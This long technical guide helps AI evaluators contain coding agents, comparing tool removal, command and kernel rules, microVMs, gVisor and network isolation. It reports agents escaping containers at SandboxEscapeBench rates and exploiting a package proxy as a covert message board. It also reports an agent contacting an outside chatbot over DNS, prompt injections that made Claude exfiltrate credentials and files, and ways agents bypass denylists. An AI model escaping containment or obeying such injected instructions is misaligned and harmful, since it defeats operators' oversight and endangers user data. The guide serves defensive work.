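Vulnerability counts for different Linux distributions are also hard to compare because the distributions record vulnerabilities differently. *SBOMproof* (2025), a paper on the inventories that list an image's software, compares Debian and Alpine versions of 20 popular images. The Debian versions had about five times as many packages and also had more known vulnerabilities. But Alpine's public tracker records a vulnerability only after its developers have fixed it, whereas Debian's covers all those that affect its supported releases. In the paper's example, Alpine's tracker listed no vulnerabilities for a download program, and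 Debian's listed two. Part of Alpine's apparent advantage therefore comes from how it keeps records. Terminal-Bench's task writers can't use Alpine in any case.

Some tools remove unused code from inside a program. *A Soundness and Precision Benchmark for Java Debloating Tools* (2025) tests whether such tools remove all of a program's unused code while keeping everything the program needs. One of them, JShrink, produced corrupted files that no longer ran.

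### What agents' images look like

Images for coding agents tend to be large, partly because software now builds many of them. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) compares seven automatic methods of preparing images for 200 code repositories. The methods' average image sizes ranged from about 1 GB to just over 4 GB. The paper's own method, Graph2Env, built the most working images, 180, at an average of 3.3 GB. It installed a compiler for 139 of the 200 repositories and seldom deleted the files that package managers had downloaded. The paper suggests a clean-up step after installation, which would save space without affecting whether the environment works. A tester could also remove the compiler at this step if the task doesn't involve compiling anything.

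A separate minimal image for every task can take up a lot of storage. According to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a paper on training coding agents without containers, SWE-Gym, a collection with one image per task, needs about 6 TB for 2,400 tasks, or 2.5 GB each. SWE-smith lets tasks share images and stores 50,000 of them in about 295 GB, or 6 MB each. In their study of popular images, Zhang and colleagues found that the older slimming tools break up the layers that images share, so a set of slimmed images can take more space than the originals. BAFFS has a mode that keeps the layers shared, although each image then retains some files it doesn't need. A tester with thousands of tasks will probably do better with a few lean bases than with an individually slimmed image for each task.

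### The substitution objection

The main objection to removing programs from an agent's container image is that most agents need a shell and an interpreter, which they can use to replace many of the removed programs.

*VulnBump* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents replace vulnerable software packages in real projects. Its container is fairly strict: the agent runs as an ordinary user and can write only to the project and a scratch directory. Its developers also removed the project's history and blocked GitHub for nearly all projects, so that agents couldn't look up the real fix. But they added a shell, the JavaScript interpreter Node.js and two utilities for processing structured data to images that already had the tools for the project's language. They also left public package servers reachable, because the task is to update packages.

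An image without a shell can still leave an agent with plenty of options if it includes a Python interpreter. NVIDIA publishes distroless images, including one for Python programs that has no shell, package manager or other system utilities. Its instructions include an example Python script that prints the path of every file under a given directory. People normally use a standard Unix utility for this, but the interpreter makes that utility unnecessary. AWS's argument about downloads has the same weakness, because a Python script can download files if the container has an internet connection.

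An agent without a network connection would struggle to rewrite a program as large as a compiler or a browser, though only experiments can show how far current models get. But most of the commands on a removal list are small, common programs, which are the easiest to replace, so a long list can give a tester a false sense of security.

The objection also applies to the slimming methods, because they all depend on knowing what the software will do. Cimplifier and BAFFS use test runs to determine this, and Han and colleagues' tool finds command names in the code. An agent's commands don't appear in any code before the run, because the model produces them one at a time. Zhang and colleagues excluded general-purpose operating system images from their study because, in their view, having no specific application makes these images unsuitable for slimming. They recommend slimming for containers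 with well-defined functions, but an agent's image is closer to the general-purpose kind.

A tester could record which programs earlier agents used and remove the rest. This would work well for repeated runs of the same model, but another model might approach the task differently and fail because a program it needs is missing. Its lower score would then reflect the image as well as the model's ability.

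### What removal still achieves

Removing unneeded programs whose files grant root's rights is worthwhile even if the agent has every interpreter available, because the agent can't recreate those rights. There are usually few such programs, so a tester can review them all, which would be impractical for 1,678 commands.

A tester can delete the file, clear its SUID bit, or turn on the kernel setting called no-new-privileges. Datadog's *The container should restrict acquiring additional privileges via suid or sgid bits* explains that under this setting, a process can't gain privileges by running programs that have these bits or attached Linux capabilities. The setting also covers programs that the tester overlooked. It doesn't help if the agent is already root, and it doesn't restrict a service that is already running as root, such as a scheduler. It also disables sudo for tasks that need it.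 Using the setting and removing the unneeded programs protects against more mistakes than either measure alone.

A smaller image also leaves less software to patch. This matters in evaluations because a pinned image doesn't receive security updates until someone changes the pin, while researchers keep finding flaws in the software it contains. Having fewer packages means fewer new flaws to assess and fewer reasons to change the image during a series of tests. The host's kernel still needs its own updates, however small the image is.

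The original advice applies in full to the other containers that many tasks use besides the agent's, such as a database, a website for the agent to use or a package mirror. Each runs one known application, so its builder can predict what it needs and the automatic slimming tools have a definite workload to observe. An agent has no shell access to these containers unless it breaks in. If it does, it is in the same position as the intruder that AWS and CIS had in mind, and a missing shell or interpreter could be a real obstacle.

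Some agents don't need a shell either. If a task gives the model only a few fixed functions, such as searching a set of documents, the tester can put those functions in a distroless image and leave out everything else. The harness may need changes first, since some harnesses, such as Inspect, use the container's shell themselves.

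## Keep the tools but restrict what they may do

A tester can also leave a program in the image and set rules on what it may do. Companies that make coding agents favour this approach because customers want agents that can use a developer's normal tools without constantly asking for permission. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that when the company runs Codex, its coding agent, low-risk everyday actions should be "frictionless" inside a bounded environment and riskier ones should stop for review.

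Asking the user to approve every action works badly because people stop reading the requests. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users approve 93% of permission requests. In October 2025, Anthropic gave its agent, Claude Code, limits that the operating system enforces. TrueFoundry's *Claude Code Sandboxing* reports 84% fewer permission prompts in Anthropic's internal tests.

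Evaluations usually run unattended, so a rule that tells the agent to ask first must be changed to allow or deny the action automatically, unless a second model reviews the request. The tester therefore depends on the rules more than a developer who is present to answer. Some rules apply to the text of a command before it runs, and others apply to what the program does as it runs.

### Checking the text of a command

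Users of Claude Code can write rules that allow a command, forbid it or make the agent ask first. Each rule is a pattern, such as a program's name followed by a wildcard that stands for any text. When the model outputs several commands combined into one, Claude Code splits them up. It then checks the deny, ask and allow rules in that order. The first match decides, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Anthropic points out that the software enforces these rules, so instructions in the prompt can influence what the model tries but not what Claude Code permits.

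A denylist is a list of forbidden commands. Chen and Lin describe a deny rule as a function *r*(*c*, *a*) that returns true or false for a command *c* with arguments *a*. The denylist blocks the command if any of its rules returns true. They define an operation *o*, such as deleting a file, by how it changes the system's state from *s* to *s′* = *o*(*s*). Several commands can make the same change, so a denylist fully blocks an operation only if it covers every command on the system that can perform it.

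Chen and Lin examined 1,709 real denylists containing 13,332 rules and found that 69.0% to 98.6% were incomplete, depending on which of seven kinds of file operation they were meant to block. A list counted as incomplete if it missed even one command, but lists meant to stop agents from reading certain files would need 217 more commands on average in a Debian container, the kind many evaluations use. The researchers did not study network operations. They conclude that a denylist should not be the main safeguard and recommend combining it with other controls. Anthropic likewise warns that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

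An allowlist is safer than a blocklist if its author forgets a command, because the harness blocks anything that isn't listed. It works well for an agent that needs only a few fixed commands. It restricts a coding agent much less, because the agent usually needs an interpreter, which can run arbitrary code.

### Checking each action as it happens

Operating-system rules apply when a program asks the kernel for a file or a network connection, so the wording of the original command makes no difference. Linux offers several kinds:

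- System-call filters can block network connections altogether, but they can't allow one file and refuse another by name.
- AppArmor uses profiles, normally written by an administrator, that list the files and Linux capabilities a program may use.
- SELinux attaches labels to processes and files. The administrator's policy states which labels may access which others.
- Landlock lets any process restrict itself, even one without special privileges, as Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock*, part of the kernel's documentation.

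Landlock's rules are attached to the files and directories themselves. A process can add further sets of rules, called layers, to those it inherited (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock LSM*). The kernel grants access only if every layer allows it, so if one layer permits the set of actions *A*₁ and another permits *A*₂, the process can perform only those in *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂. An agent therefore can't gain access by adding a more permissive layer.

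Coding agents combine these mechanisms. According to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025), in November 2025 Codex on Linux used Landlock to control files and a system-call filter to block the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now lists bubblewrap and a system-call filter as the default. Bubblewrap, which Claude Code also uses, starts a program with a restricted view of the file system. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* notes that Claude Code's limits also cover any scripts and programs that a command starts.

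*Sandlock* (2026) presents a tool that controls Landlock and system-call filters through one policy and needs no administrator rights. The kernel enforces the fixed rules, while a separate supervisor makes decisions that depend on what the program is doing at the time.

### The same rule written both ways

Suppose a tester wants a program to read the project folder and nothing else.

A text rule for this might be "Allow the file viewer if the path starts with the project folder's name, and refuse every other command." The harness compares each command with the rule and runs it or refuses it. The tester can be sure that no other form of command runs, but not that the file is in the project folder, because a name inside the folder can be a link to a file elsewhere. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* advise finding the real file behind a path before checking where it is.

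That advice solves the problem for a simple file viewer, but not for a program that runs the project's tests, because the test command might not include any file names. The text rule can allow or refuse the test program, but it can't control which files the program opens after it starts.

To express the rule with Landlock, the tester uses a small launcher that works in four steps:

1. The launcher lists the kinds of file access that the kernel should control. Landlock doesn't restrict any kind missing from this list.
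2. It adds a rule that allows reading inside the project folder.
3. It turns on the no-new-privileges setting.
4. It applies the rules to itself and starts the test program, which inherits them.

The kernel now refuses if the test program or anything it starts tries to open a file outside the folder, even if the request comes from a script or goes through a link. This holds as long as the kernel works correctly and the launcher doesn't pass on files it opened before applying the rules.

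Taken literally, "nothing else" would stop most programs from starting, because they have to read their own code and shared libraries. An example in the Linux kernel documentation allows programs to read the directory that holds most installed software. Anthropic gives a looser configuration for Claude Code that blocks the user's home directory except the project folder and leaves the rest of the computer readable. The tester should make sure the readable directories contain no passwords or scoring tests.

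The Landlock rule also doesn't restrict outside services that can read files for the program, such as the Docker daemon, which the program can reach through the Docker control socket. A file rule doesn't stop a program from sending data out, which is why Anthropic says that effective sandboxing needs both file and network limits.

Landlock can restrict connections by port number, but many websites use the same port. Claude Code therefore sends traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy allows only approved sites. Anthropic warns that the proxy relies on the site name the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may still reach other sites.

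### Generating system-call filters automatically

Few testers know which of several hundred system calls a program needs. *Confine* (Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, 2020) introduced a tool that identifies them for Docker containers. The tool starts a container and records which programs run in the first 30 seconds. It then analyses the code of those programs and their libraries to find the system calls they could make, and writes a filter that blocks the others.

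Unlike tools that only monitor a program as it runs, Confine also finds rarely used system calls. The nginx web server, for example, makes one call only when its cache is full and it has to delete old files.

Ghavamnia and colleagues tested Confine on 150 public images. It blocked at least 145 of 326 system calls for about half of the images and at least 100 for the rest. Docker's default filter at the time fully blocked 49. Confine's filters neutralised 51 known kernel vulnerabilities in addition to the 25 that the default already covered.

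The researchers assumed an attacker with full access to the container, which is close to an agent's position. But they also assumed that the container runs one application and that its user can list any programs the tool misses. As with automatic slimming, these assumptions don't hold for an agent. A filter based on the first 30 seconds could block system calls that a program written later legitimately needs. The tester could analyse every program in the image instead, but the filter would have to allow every call any of them might make, so it would probably block far fewer.

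Later tools produced tighter filters. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, reports that Prof-gen combined code analysis with test runs. Its filters were 20.2% more compact than Confine's and blocked 36.4% more system calls linked to known vulnerabilities. *BEACON* (2025) generates policies by observing containers in different environments, and its developers describe it as compatible with any server image. Such tools suit the databases and websites that run alongside an agent, for the same reason that automatic slimming does.

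### Using these rules in an evaluation container

Coding agents' built-in limits are designed mainly for developers' own computers, and some defaults are wrong for an unattended test. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, the agent shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may request permission to run it outside the sandbox. Anthropic provides settings to turn off both behaviours, and testers should use them.

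The sandbox also applies only to shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in file tools follow the permission rules instead. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything. Anthropic recommends placing the whole agent inside an isolated environment to cover the file tools as well.

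Running the agent in a container can break the inner sandbox, because the container may block kernel features that bubblewrap needs. In that case, OpenAI advises configuring the container to provide the isolation and running Codex without its own sandbox. Anthropic offers a mode that works in such containers but says this mode "considerably weakens security". A tester who relies on both the container and the inner sandbox may therefore be protected only by the container.

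Testers can find this out with a harmless trial before the evaluation starts. The UT Austin course has students ask Codex to write a file outside its permitted folders, refuse the permission prompt, and confirm that no file appeared. Testers can run a similar check without the model by using a script in the container to attempt one forbidden read, one forbidden write and one forbidden connection.

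OpenAI's cloud version of Codex lets the container use the network to install software and access any secrets it needs during set-up. Before the agent starts, Codex removes the secrets and, by default, turns off the network. Many evaluations could do the same, since they need downloads and secrets only to prepare the task.

### Rules and isolation in the research literature

A tester deciding whether to spend time on better rules or a stronger boundary will find few direct comparisons. The July 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* sorts 39 papers into 17 categories. Five cover isolation and six cover access control, meaning systems that grant an agent specific permissions. None of these 11 compares its method with one from the other category on a shared benchmark.

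Most of the success rates in the papers come from attacks that the researchers designed themselves. One access-control system in the survey cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy. This is a strong result, but it doesn't show whether isolation would have stopped the same attacks or whether using both would have been better. The survey proposes testing both kinds of defence on the weaknesses in SandboxEscapeBench, and testing access-control systems against the gaps that Chen and Lin found.

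All the access-control systems in the survey assume that someone has written a correct policy. Chen and Lin's results give reason to doubt that assumption, since their lists came from developers who had presumably tried to cover the operations they cared about. An operating-system rule can also be wrong, for example by leaving a directory with passwords readable, but it is easier to review because the tester can check a short list of permitted folders and sites instead of trying to think of every possible command.

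Even a correct policy won't stop an agent from taking unwanted actions that its permissions allow. For example, if an agent may write to the project folder, file rules won't stop it from making changes there that nobody wanted. The survey describes a benchmark that measures how often agents take unrequested actions. Claude Code's rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed a sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do.

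### What text rules are still good for

Text rules can still prevent accidents. The UT Austin slides call deny patterns "guardrails against accidents", and Anthropic says that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces. An agent that deletes the wrong folder will probably use the usual command, which is the one most likely to be on the deny list. The course's instructor has about 20 such rules, allows all other shell commands, and relies on saved copies of the work if something goes wrong. In an evaluation, a few such rules can stop a careless command from ruining a run.

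The other argument for text rules is that they reduce permission prompts, since users can approve routine commands in advance. Operating-system limits can do this too, and Anthropic's 84% reduction came from those limits. In one Claude Code mode, commands inside the sandbox run without approval because the same file and network limits apply to all of them. Fewer prompts help a developer who would otherwise approve each command, but they don't matter in an unattended evaluation, where text rules are mainly useful for preventing accidents.

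## Keep the tools and strengthen the boundary

A tester can also assume that the agent controls everything inside the container, including the root account, and rely only on the defenses around the container. The image can then keep its shell, compiler and package manager. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) starts from this assumption in designing a stronger sandbox. It argues that training a model to behave well reduces the risk but gives no guarantee, so operators should treat the agent as potentially malicious and enforce their rules outside the environment it runs in.

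The tester has to predict less when strengthening the boundary than when slimming an image or writing command rules. The tester only needs to know what the task requires from outside the container, and some tasks require nothing from outside.

### The NCSC's advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things their operators had not approved. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC says agents should always run in a sandbox and warns that a model's built-in safeguards may fail. For particularly risky work, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment the most robust choice, with the necessary tools and information downloaded beforehand.

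The NCSC ranks compute isolation on four levels, from an agent running beside other workloads with no separation to one running on dedicated hardware. The agency warns that agents may find flaws or configuration mistakes in the sandbox, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks.

Running the container inside a virtual machine, as Marchand and colleagues did, is a practical way to get two layers. The container removes Linux capabilities and system calls the task doesn't need, so the agent has to escape the container before it can attack the virtual machine with full privileges.

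Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the NCSC also advises operators to separate the agent from its supporting services and from the model. An agent that breaks into a package mirror, for example, should not find the model's files or other agents' results on the same machine.

### MicroVMs

A microVM is a small virtual machine that runs a single workload. The best-known program for running microVMs is Firecracker. Amazon Web Services uses it for two of its cloud services. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, reports that the commercial agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox use it too. OpenAI moved to microVMs after its July 2026 incident.

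A request from the agent passes through a microVM in four steps:

1. A program makes a system call, for instance to save a file.
2. The microVM's own kernel, called the guest kernel, handles the call. The host's kernel does not receive it.
3. If the request needs a disk or a network, the guest kernel writes it into memory shared with a simulated device and signals the device.
4. The software behind that device, which runs outside the microVM, reads the request, carries it out and signals back.

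An agent with root in the microVM controls the guest kernel, but to reach the host it still needs a flaw in the simulated devices or in the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines. Firecracker offers only a few simple devices, so less of its code handles data from the agent. *The Computer System Trail* (2026), an introduction to virtualisation, contrasts Firecracker with QEMU, an older and "bulky" program that does the same job.

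The choice of virtual machine software seems to matter. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that a model specialised in cyber security escaped from an ordinary virtual machine three times but failed to escape from Firecracker. This was one tester's informal trial on a single computer, and the tester thought the model might have escaped Firecracker with more time.

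A microVM makes most programs that carry authority harmless to the host. For example, a privilege-switching program can make the agent root only inside the microVM, which holds nothing except the task. Interpreters and compilers also become less dangerous, because the agent's code can't make system calls to the host's kernel. But a microVM doesn't restrict network clients if the tester gives it an open connection, or cloud clients if the tester puts credentials inside it.

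The main drawback is start-up time. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox built on Firecracker, puts it in the low hundreds of milliseconds and describes this as fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine. *Sandlock* argues that such overhead is disproportionate for a Python command that takes 50 milliseconds. That is a good reason not to start a microVM for every command, but an evaluation can use a single one for the whole run.

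Kata Containers is software that runs each container, or group of containers, in its own lightweight virtual machine. The guest kernel is a real Linux kernel, so testers can often keep their existing images. Red Hat (2026), which sells a version of Kata Containers, explains that an attack on the kernel from inside such a container affects the guest kernel and not the host's.

### User-space kernels

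gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host. The substitute runs as an ordinary program, outside the host's own kernel, so engineers call it a user-space kernel. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) describes its two parts. Sentry imitates a Linux kernel and answers most of the container's system calls itself. Gofer passes requests for files to the host's operating system. The paper rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than that of Kata Containers because the host still handles some system calls.

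gVisor therefore protects the host from the same programs as a microVM does, though less completely. It also has no effect on programs that open a channel, unless the tester restricts the network as well.

*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, reports that gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. That is negligible when the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files in sequence took roughly 20% to 40% longer, which the paper considers acceptable because its agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. A coding agent that repeatedly compiles a large project reads many more files, so the delay could matter if the task has a time limit.

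gVisor can also cause compatibility problems. *Sandlock* singles out build tools, some of which depend on fine details of how Linux handles system calls. A build might then fail because of gVisor, and the tester could mistake this for the agent's error. Running each task's reference solution under gVisor before testing any models would reveal most of these cases.

### No network by default

The third group of programs, those that open a channel, depends on the network rules. The NCSC recommends denying all connections and then allowing only those the task requires. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists the agency's four levels of network access:

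- Level 1: the agent can reach the whole internet.
- Level 2: it can reach an approved list of destinations.
- Level 3: it can reach only the service that runs its model.
- Level 4: it can reach nothing outside, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

Few testers can run a commercial model inside their own sandbox, but they can isolate the container completely if the harness stays outside it, as it does in Inspect. Agent software installed in the container needs at least level 3 access.

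Without a network connection, network clients, browsers and package managers can't reach any outside system. This doesn't slow the container down, but the tester has to prepare the packages, documents and copies of websites that the task needs. Tasks that involve searching the live web become impossible. The NCSC suggests a proxy that requires a person to approve unusual connections, but this is little help when a test runs unattended overnight.

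Denying traffic by default is a long-established practice, but AI companies have not always followed it. The blogger Alderson quotes a commitment from Anthropic's 2026 report on its security improvements: "Setting our computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default". Alderson infers that the clusters previously lacked good controls on outbound traffic.

The rule also has to cover traffic that testers may not think of as a connection, such as requests to DNS, the system that looks up website addresses. If testers block web traffic but leave DNS open, an agent can still communicate with the outside. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, mentions that OpenAI paused some training runs in September 2026 after an agent used DNS to contact an outside chatbot.

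### Credentials and rules outside the agent's machine

Some tasks need cloud clients, version control or other programs that depend on a credential, such as a password or access token. A proxy outside the container can let the agent use such a service without seeing the credential. The agent sends a request without the credential, and the proxy checks whether the rules allow it. If they do, the proxy adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the answer.

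This prevents the agent from stealing the key, but the agent can still misuse it by making requests that the rules allow. A key that can only read one folder is therefore safer than one that can manage the whole account. The NCSC also recommends credentials with the shortest practical lifetime.

The proxy must be out of the agent's reach. Red Hat points out that OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents under a policy, is vulnerable when its proxy and supervisor share a kernel with the agent. An attack on that kernel could corrupt the software that enforces the policy.

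Abdollahi and colleagues solve this by using two virtual machines, which the processor isolates from each other and from the host. One holds the agent and its tools, and the other holds the policy, credentials and logs. The second machine also provides the agent's only connections to the outside, a simulated disk and a communication channel. Even if the agent takes over its own kernel, it still has to send every file and network request through the second machine.

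In tests on a development board, the design slowed file access and short network messages by less than 15%, but it cut data transfer rates by 51% to 70%. The slowdown would mainly affect agents that download large datasets, rather than those that mostly exchange short messages. The design also needs a recent security feature of Arm processors, and adapting it to AMD or Intel processors would require those companies' cooperation. Most testers can't install it as a product yet, but they can use it as a guide to where the rules and credentials belong.

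### A fresh environment for every run

Deleting the environment after each run removes any program, scheduled job or altered setting the agent left behind, so they can't affect the next run. An agent can still misuse the utilities during its own run. Trail of Bits recommends a clean environment for each use and a limit on how long an agent can operate. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* likewise advises operators to manage the lifetime of sandboxes so that code and secrets don't accumulate in them.

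Starting each new environment takes time, as does fetching or rebuilding anything the previous one had saved, such as downloaded packages. Storing those packages in the image avoids much of the delay.

Testers need to copy the logs out before they delete the environment, preferably while the agent is still running. They also need to reset shared services. During the OpenAI incident, according to Green, agents used a package proxy as a message board. Deleting their containers would not have erased the messages stored there.

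### How Anthropic contains Claude

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) shows how the company combined these measures. It covers three products, each with a different kind of isolation.

The claude.ai chat service runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The agent can't reach the user's computer, so Anthropic's main concerns are protecting its own systems and keeping customers' data separate.

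Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine. Anthropic at first relied mainly on permission prompts, because developers can usually judge a shell command. It later added an operating-system sandbox that allows reading, limits writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default.

Claude Cowork also runs on the user's machine, but its users do general office work and often can't judge a shell command, so Anthropic put it in a full virtual machine that can see only the folders the user has shared. The user's credentials stay on the host, and the virtual machine gets a limited session token that can be revoked separately. This case is the closest to an unattended evaluation, where nobody is present to judge commands.

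At first, Anthropic ran the whole agent inside Cowork's virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working if the machine failed to start. The company then moved the part that communicates with the model to the host and kept running code inside the virtual machine. The agent can now help the user find out why the machine won't start. Inspect divides the work in a similar way.

Anthropic describes several things it got wrong:

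- **Files read too early.** Claude Code loaded a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder. An attacker could put instructions in those settings that ran immediately. Anthropic now waits for the user's answer before it reads them.
- **Instructions from a trusted user.** In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have helped, since the instructions came from the user and gave the model's safeguards nothing unusual to detect.
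- **A leak through an approved service.** Cowork's proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. A malicious file in a shared folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account at Anthropic.
- **Less visibility for defenders.** Companies' security software on the host couldn't see inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring.

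The leak is the most important of these for a tester. Heaton writes that an approved list of destinations closes the route by which an agent could leak what it reads, but Cowork had such a list and the data still leaked. Anthropic writes, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Even the NCSC's level 3 would have allowed the leak, because the data went to the service that runs the model.

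Anthropic's fix was a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. That placement is a reasonable compromise for a product whose agent normally has an ordinary account. A tester who assumes the agent may become root should put the equivalent check outside the agent's environment.

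Anthropic concluded that the established parts, including gVisor, the hypervisor and the system-call filter, held up, while the software it had written around them failed. This is one company's report on its own products, and it mostly describes accidents and outside attackers rather than an agent trying to escape. Still, it suggests that testers should spend their review time on their own proxies, scripts and configuration.

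### Whether sandboxing is sufficient

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up this question on September 30, 2026, and described his role as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. He begins with the OpenAI incident, in which agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package proxy that was their only permitted way out. An internal team had seen an agent posting messages there in late May but did nothing. A better-protected proxy might have stopped the agents, but it would not have made anyone act on the warning.

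The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, offers evidence that ordinary containment would have prevented much of the trouble. In most of the incidents it reviewed, the agent used network access that the operator had given it, deliberately or by a configuration mistake, rather than escaping from a sandbox. The group adds that sandboxes can have flaws and that their controls may not be detailed enough.

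Others reply that a sandbox is only part of a much larger system. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) quotes an OpenAI developer who agreed that sandboxing is important but said the problem is "not as simple" as putting the model in a sandbox. The engineer considers the OpenAI incident completely avoidable, but argues that cyber evaluations need nested layers of isolation with monitoring throughout. The difficulty then becomes processing millions of early warning signs quickly enough to act on them.

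Each reply is right for a different kind of evaluation. If a task needs nothing from outside, the tester can cut every connection, and safety depends mostly on whether the boundary holds. If the agent needs live websites or other people's systems, it can do harm with access the tester meant to give it, and stronger isolation doesn't address that. Abdollahi and colleagues assume an agent that controls its entire virtual machine, but they exclude the misuse of authorised services from their design's guarantees.

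For such tasks, testers also need to watch the run and be able to stop it. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its evaluations around October 1, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests.

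Stopping the model may not be enough, because programs it has already started can keep running. The NCSC therefore advises operators to make sure they can cut the agent's network access and its link to the model at once. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), Australia's cyber security agency tells testers to try out their emergency shutdown procedures.

### Permitted services and files that leave the container

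Anthropic now treats each entry on an allowlist as permission to use everything the approved site offers. A site may accept uploads, publish messages or fetch other pages on request. A tester should list what each permitted service can do, turn off the functions the task doesn't need, and patch and monitor the service as carefully as the sandbox. This applies to package mirrors, log collectors and databases, and to the harness, which processes text and files the agent produced.

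Files taken out of the container can cause harm after the run has ended. A script can do damage when a researcher runs it on a laptop, and the fault in Claude Code shows that just opening a project folder can run code. A text file can affect another AI agent that reads it. When Anthropic's staff discussed the prompt from their internal exercise in the company chat, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents also read the chat. The staff added a marker to the thread so they could tell if an agent picked up the instructions.

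*Tracekit Box* makes a separate decision about each changed file before it leaves the sandbox. A tester can get much of the same benefit by copying out only the files needed for the score and treating them as data. If scoring requires running the agent's program, it is safer to run it in a second disposable container without network access or credentials than on the host.

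## Does a missing tool stop a capable agent?

The three approaches differ first on what happens when an agent needs a program that isn't in the image. Testers should focus on removing tools if a missing program stops the agent, but on restrictions or a stronger boundary if the agent writes a substitute.

No published study appears to have directly tested whether a missing tool stops an agent from escaping a container. In the best measurements of escape, agents had the same tools in every task, and the studies that removed tools measured other kinds of work. Together, they suggest that a missing tool seldom stops a strong model that can still write and run code, though a missing component that the model can't recreate sometimes does.

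### How SandboxEscapeBench works

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and UK AISI, released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 and later added results for newer models. In each of the benchmark's 18 tasks, the agent has to escape from a deliberately weakened container into the virtual machine around it.

Four of the weaknesses are in orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers. Eight are in the software that runs a single container or in its settings, and six involve the kernel. All are publicly documented. According to UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the institute also keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations.

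The agent isn't told which weakness the container has, and it gets the same standard command-line utilities in every task. It has internet access but no search tool. In the first round, each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

The researchers wrote a working solution for every task, so a failure can't mean the task was impossible. One security expert rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 (easiest) to 5, and two others rated them independently. Their ratings agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement).

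### How often the models escaped

For five of the 13 models with full results, the table gives the share of completed runs in which the model escaped. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the best in the first round, and the last two models came later.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
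| 1 | 3 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 0% | 41% | 41% | 71% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 14% | 47% | 87% |
| All | 18 | 18% | 49% | 52% | 68% | 84% |

The two easiest levels use common configuration mistakes, such as giving a container far too many privileges or access to the Docker control socket. A security professional would need less than half an hour for each. The best first-round models succeeded every time. UK AISI warns that such mistakes easily arise in developers' tools and hastily built test set-ups.

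Marchand and colleagues report a 40% success rate for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 at level 3. The table shows 41% because it leaves out runs that didn't finish. In their text, they report no successes at levels 4 and 5 in the first round, but their full results include two by Opus 4.5, out of 14 completed runs at level 5.

The paper gives two overall rates for Opus 4.5, 0.49 and 56%, without explaining the difference. In the full results, 0.49 matches the share of planned runs in which Opus 4.5 escaped (44 of 90), and 56% matches the share of tasks it solved at least once (10 of 18). Counting only the 84 completed runs, it escaped in 52%.

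Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all 18 tasks at least once, compared with 56% of tasks for Opus 4.5. The share of successful runs rose from 52% for Opus 4.5 to 84% for Mythos Preview.

Part of that improvement may come from a larger budget, because the newer models could use 100 million tokens per run, 40 times as many as before. In the first round, each tenfold increase in tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many first-round runs cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to try again or let the agent work longer.

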